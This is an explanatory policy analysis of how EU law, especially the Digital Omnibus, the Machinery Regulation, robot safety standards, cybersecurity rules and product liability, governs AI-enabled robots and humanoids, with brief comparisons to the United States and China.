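The European Union's Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. AI qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds speed or convenience does not qualify. In a hospital delivery robot, the software that detects people is a safety component, but the software that chooses the quickest lift is one only if a fault in it could hurt someone.

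The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. According to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, these include human oversight. The table shows how the new dates fit with other EU laws that cover robots.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act bans, such as on AI that harmfully exploits people's age or disability |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
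| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products (originally 2 August 2027), and the deadline for equivalent machinery rules |

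### Why machinery is different

The AI Act sorts product laws into two groups. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products under the first group, which covers medical devices and most other consumer and industrial products. Almost none of the duties apply directly to products under the second, which covers cars and aircraft, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into each sector's law. The Omnibus moved machinery from the first group to the second. Article 14 can therefore apply directly to a surgical robot, which is a medical device, but not to the safety AI in a factory arm.

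*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online commentary, argues that the EU has moved the protection rather than dropped it. The European Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among others. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says manufacturers benefit because they should not need separate assessments for the AI and the machine, but that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

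Protection against discrimination could be lost in the move. The Commission has to add "health and safety requirements", but the AI Act's rules on data also deal with discrimination, which may not injure anyone. A robot that serves some workers more slowly because of their accent is unfair but not obviously unsafe, and it is unclear whether the new requirements would cover it.

The Omnibus also does not require the Commission to carry over Article 26 of the AI Act, under which an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers still have general duties under workplace safety law. But the Uber crash in Arizona suggests that a specific duty would be useful, because a well-designed stop control does little good if the company neglects the person meant to use it.

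### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements address problems that researchers have found in robots and automated workplaces.

| Problem | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| The robot sets the worker's pace | Avoid a work rate determined by the machine |
| People cannot watch a quiet display for long | Avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration |
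| Nobody knows what the robot will do next | Where relevant, have it communicate what it is going to do and why |
| The robot learns something dangerous | Keep it within its defined task and space, and prevent dangerous changes to its safety settings |
| Someone tampers with its software | Protect safety-critical software and record any intervention |
| Investigators cannot reconstruct a decision | Keep data on the safety software's decisions for one year |
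| The robot needs correcting | Make correction possible "at all times" to keep the machine safe |

The rules on pace and monitoring are surprisingly close to the recommendations that follow from Bainbridge's work. They are also weaker than they appear in the table, because the maker only has to reduce stress and fatigue "to the minimum possible". More generally, if current technology cannot fully achieve one of the Regulation's safety objectives, the maker has to get as close as it can.

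The maker keeps the records so that a national authority can check whether the machine complies, but the Regulation does not give an injured worker the right to see them.

The rules on emergency stops allow robots to move into a minimum-risk state. A stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it can trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid could therefore crouch before its motors lose power. The maker can leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, but can never use one as a substitute for other safeguards.

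Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, outside assessment is compulsory for six categories, two of which cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A robot that keeps learning in the warehouse presumably has it, but a model trained at the factory and then left unchanged until the next update may not, even though its decisions are just as hard to explain. An expert group is drafting a guide that covers AI, but it will not be binding, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

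A maker can probably avoid compulsory outside assessment by using a conventional laser scanner to protect people and the learned model only to plan tasks. This is mostly a good incentive, because simple, independent safeguards are easier to test. But a scanner only prevents collisions, so it would not stop the robot from putting a power bank on a hot cooktop, as some models in *HazardArena* did.

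### What the standards add

A law might require a machine to stop safely without specifying how reliable the stop must be. Standards supply such details. They are voluntary, but once the European Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can still prove safety in another way, though few would choose the extra work. The Robot Report, a trade publication, therefore overstated the effect of listing when it expected ISO 10218:2025 to become "a mandatory requirement for market access".

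ISO 10218:2025 is the main standard for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, it limits the force and pressure of contact with people, and the limits depend on whether the robot traps a body part or only pushes it. It also includes new cybersecurity requirements and the rules for keeping a safe distance from workers. Very weak robots have lighter requirements.

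For each safety function, the standard suggests a performance level, which corresponds to a maximum rate of dangerous failures. A protective stop, triggered for instance when a scanner detects a person, has a default level of "d", or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The default for an emergency stop is "c", or fewer than three. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, the limits are

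- protective stop: 4,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 4 failures a year
- emergency stop: 4,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 12 failures a year.

It makes sense for the emergency stop to be less reliable if it is a backup and the robot normally stops by itself, because a failure harms someone only if the function was needed at the time.

These levels are hard to apply to a learned model. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from data on thousands of relays, but they have no comparable data for a new vision model. To show by testing alone that the model fails less than once in a million hours, they would need to run it for about three million hours without a failure, which would take one robot more than 340 years.

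The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the standard on 7 September 2026, 19 months after the standard was published. That list is under the old directive and expires on 20 January 2027, so the presumption of conformity it gives lasts about four and a half months unless the Commission also lists the standard under the new Regulation. In April, the Commission called its first list under the Regulation a priority.

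ISO 10218 excludes places where the public has access from its scope (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482 covers service robots in homes, shops and public buildings. In mid-2026, makers still had only its 2014 edition, and a final draft of the replacement was awaiting approval.

BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies the methods of safety engineering to ethics. A designer looks for ethical hazards, such as a user becoming dependent on a robot or mistaking it for a friend, then estimates each risk and tries to reduce it. Of these standards, BS 8611 comes closest to addressing He and colleagues' ethical concerns, but it only gives guidance and sets no requirements that a maker could fail to meet.

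### A standard for robots that can fall over

No published safety standard properly covers a humanoid robot in a warehouse. When the international standards work was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, said that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

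ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". By mid-2026, ISO had a committee draft, an early stage. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard is unlikely to be published before mid-2028. Work on a parallel European version began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry by DIN, the German standards body.

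The draft covers only workplaces that restrict public access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls throughout, and it leaves installation at a particular site to a second part. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 talk for the standards organisation ASTM, Aaron Prather listed emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. The draft will do little about either because it applies only to closed workplaces.

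In July, ISO (2026) published tests of how well legged service robots move, but these don't measure safety. A planned standard on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots was still a working draft. Another draft covers the quality, security and privacy of the datasets used to train humanoids.

### One humanoid, two sets of rules

Suppose a company starts selling a two-legged humanoid to EU warehouses in March 2027 and to households two years later.

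A walking robot used in a warehouse counts as machinery, so its maker has to assess its risks, including those from any way the maker intends its behaviour to evolve. A power failure must not create a hazard, but this robot falls over without power. There is no finished standard to follow, so the maker has to produce its own argument and evidence that the design is safe. The easiest solution is to keep people away, for example by fencing off the robot's route. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres when it falls, and people further away if it is walking or carrying a box.

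The AI Act lists scoring workers' performance as a high-risk use. If a robot's AI scores the people working nearby, the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, apply directly to the scoring system from December 2027, even though the robot itself is machinery.

The home version may face fewer specific rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them. The European Union gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The maker of a humanoid that does laundry could argue that it is also a household appliance. If regulators agreed, the Machinery Regulation would not require the maker to explain what the robot is about to do, keep it within a defined task, or record its safety decisions.

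Its AI would probably not be high-risk either. A robot with Wi-Fi may need an outside check of its radio, but under the Omnibus, a check that concerns only radio interference does not make a product's AI high-risk.

Some rules would still apply to home humanoids if they were not treated as machinery. Since December 2024, EU law has required consumer products in general to be safe, and safety assessments must consider any ability to learn. Connected radio equipment has had to protect personal data since August 2025. But it would be perverse to have more detailed rules for a robot behind a fence with trained adults than for the same robot in a kitchen with a toddler. The simplest remedy is to treat home humanoids as machinery, because machinery makers already have to allow for consumers' lack of experience.

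The AI Act's rules on deception also apply in the home, but they are narrow. The robot's owner must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. That rule does not cover a robot that a person secretly controls, as a member of staff does with the hospital robot in Tartu. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only if the AI distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a robotic cat that whimpers until its owner renews a cheap subscription might well be legal.

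### If someone hacks the robot or it hurts someone

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, whether in warehouses or homes. From December 2027, makers will have to design these products securely and fix vulnerabilities in them, normally for at least five years. Makers already have to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act.

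From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation applies its own security requirements, which cover attacks that could make a machine dangerous. The European Commission had asked for supporting standards by 20 January 2026, but the main one was not due for publication until October. Many companies asked for a postponement. In April, the Commission did not expect to grant one, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B".

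The new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, and the victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The nurse hit by the delivery robot with the frozen sensor would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence such as the robot's log. If the technology is so complex that she would still struggle to prove her case, the court can presume a defect that seems likely. Makers also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce.

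Liability under the Directive gives makers a reason to prevent injuries that no specific rule anticipates. It does much less to address the other immediate concerns, because the Directive compensates only for injury, recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost data. Someone who was filmed or treated unfairly by a robot has to rely on data protection or discrimination law.

### The United States and China

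The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, but the federal workplace safety agency has no specific standard for robots. Industry has adopted a voluntary national version of ISO 10218. The maker of our humanoid could sell it to American homes without government approval, but would have to report dangerous defects and could face a recall or a lawsuit.

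The American approach therefore depends more on what happens after a product reaches people. This can be slow to protect the first victims, but it is not necessarily weak. California's ban on Waymo's freeway rides took effect within a week of the incidents near Burlingame, faster than a standards committee could have acted. However, driverless cars are a special case because companies need a state permit to run them in California, whereas nobody needs a permit for a humanoid robot in a kitchen.

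China relies heavily on national standards, many of them voluntary, and on official guidance. Its 2018 standard for personal assistance robots is based on ISO 13482. Under non-binding guidelines published in Shanghai in 2024, makers should ensure that humanoids do not threaten human security and protect human dignity. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards that includes safety and ethics. Makers must also follow China's data protection law.

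European rules will still affect Chinese robots. Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids shipped worldwide, and any they sell in the EU must meet EU requirements. A company may find it cheaper to build one compliant design for every market than to maintain two designs.

### What is binding and what is not

EU law covers all five properties of a trustworthy robot to some extent, though often only where a failure could injure someone.

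| Property | Binding in the EU | Voluntary or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | General duty to sell safe products, with detailed rules for machinery | Agreed tests for robots that balance |
| Security | Protection from dangerous tampering, and wider duties from December 2027 | A supporting standard was late |
| System health | Control faults in machinery must not create hazards | A general duty to diagnose and report faults |
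| Human-machine interaction | Rules on stopping, stress and explaining planned actions, for machinery | How accurate or detailed an explanation must be (IEEE 7001 is voluntary) |
| Law and ethics | Data protection, discrimination law and bans on some harmful AI | Most of what BS 8611 covers, such as emotional dependence |

The Machinery Regulation also protects domestic animals, including farm animals, "where appropriate". This may protect a cat from a robotic lawnmower, but not a wild animal such as a hedgehog.

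Legal coverage varies more between the three phases than between the properties. Binding rules cover most immediate concerns, but they are weakest on deception. For the near and medium term, EU employers above a certain size have to consult staff about major changes to their work, and machinery makers should avoid designs that set the pace for workers. No rule makes a robot maker responsible for the jobs its product eliminates, and no EU law gives robots rights.

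The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it lists loss of human control as one of these risks. The Act's duties apply to the model's developer, who may have no part in making the robot. No EU rule forbids building superintelligence, which He and colleagues want developers to avoid.

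### Do the delays weaken protection?

The European Union justified the Omnibus by pointing out that standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This argument is serious because "effective oversight" could mean many things for a robot arm, and without a standard, each company would have to guess what an inspector would accept. A wrong guess would hurt small and medium-sized companies most, and they make up about 98% of companies in the machinery sector.

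Critics see the deal as a retreat under pressure from industry. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls it the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation and reports that the machinery exemption followed lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The exemption may still be justified, since duplicate assessments are a real burden, but the lobbying is a good reason to read the Commission's replacement requirements closely.

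The delay probably matters less for factory robots than it seems, because the Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027. Makers will have to deal with self-learning behaviour, tampering and stress about 18 months before the new AI requirements are due. The delay matters more for surgical robots, because the AI Act's own rules on oversight and data will apply to them a year later than planned.

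The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once supporting measures were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that lawmakers instead fixed the start at those dates. The public loses only the chance of an earlier start if the standards are ready sooner, and companies know exactly when the duties begin. Under either plan, companies could face the duties before the standards are finished.

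The treatment of older designs is harder to defend. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) Makers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the robot easier to oversee.
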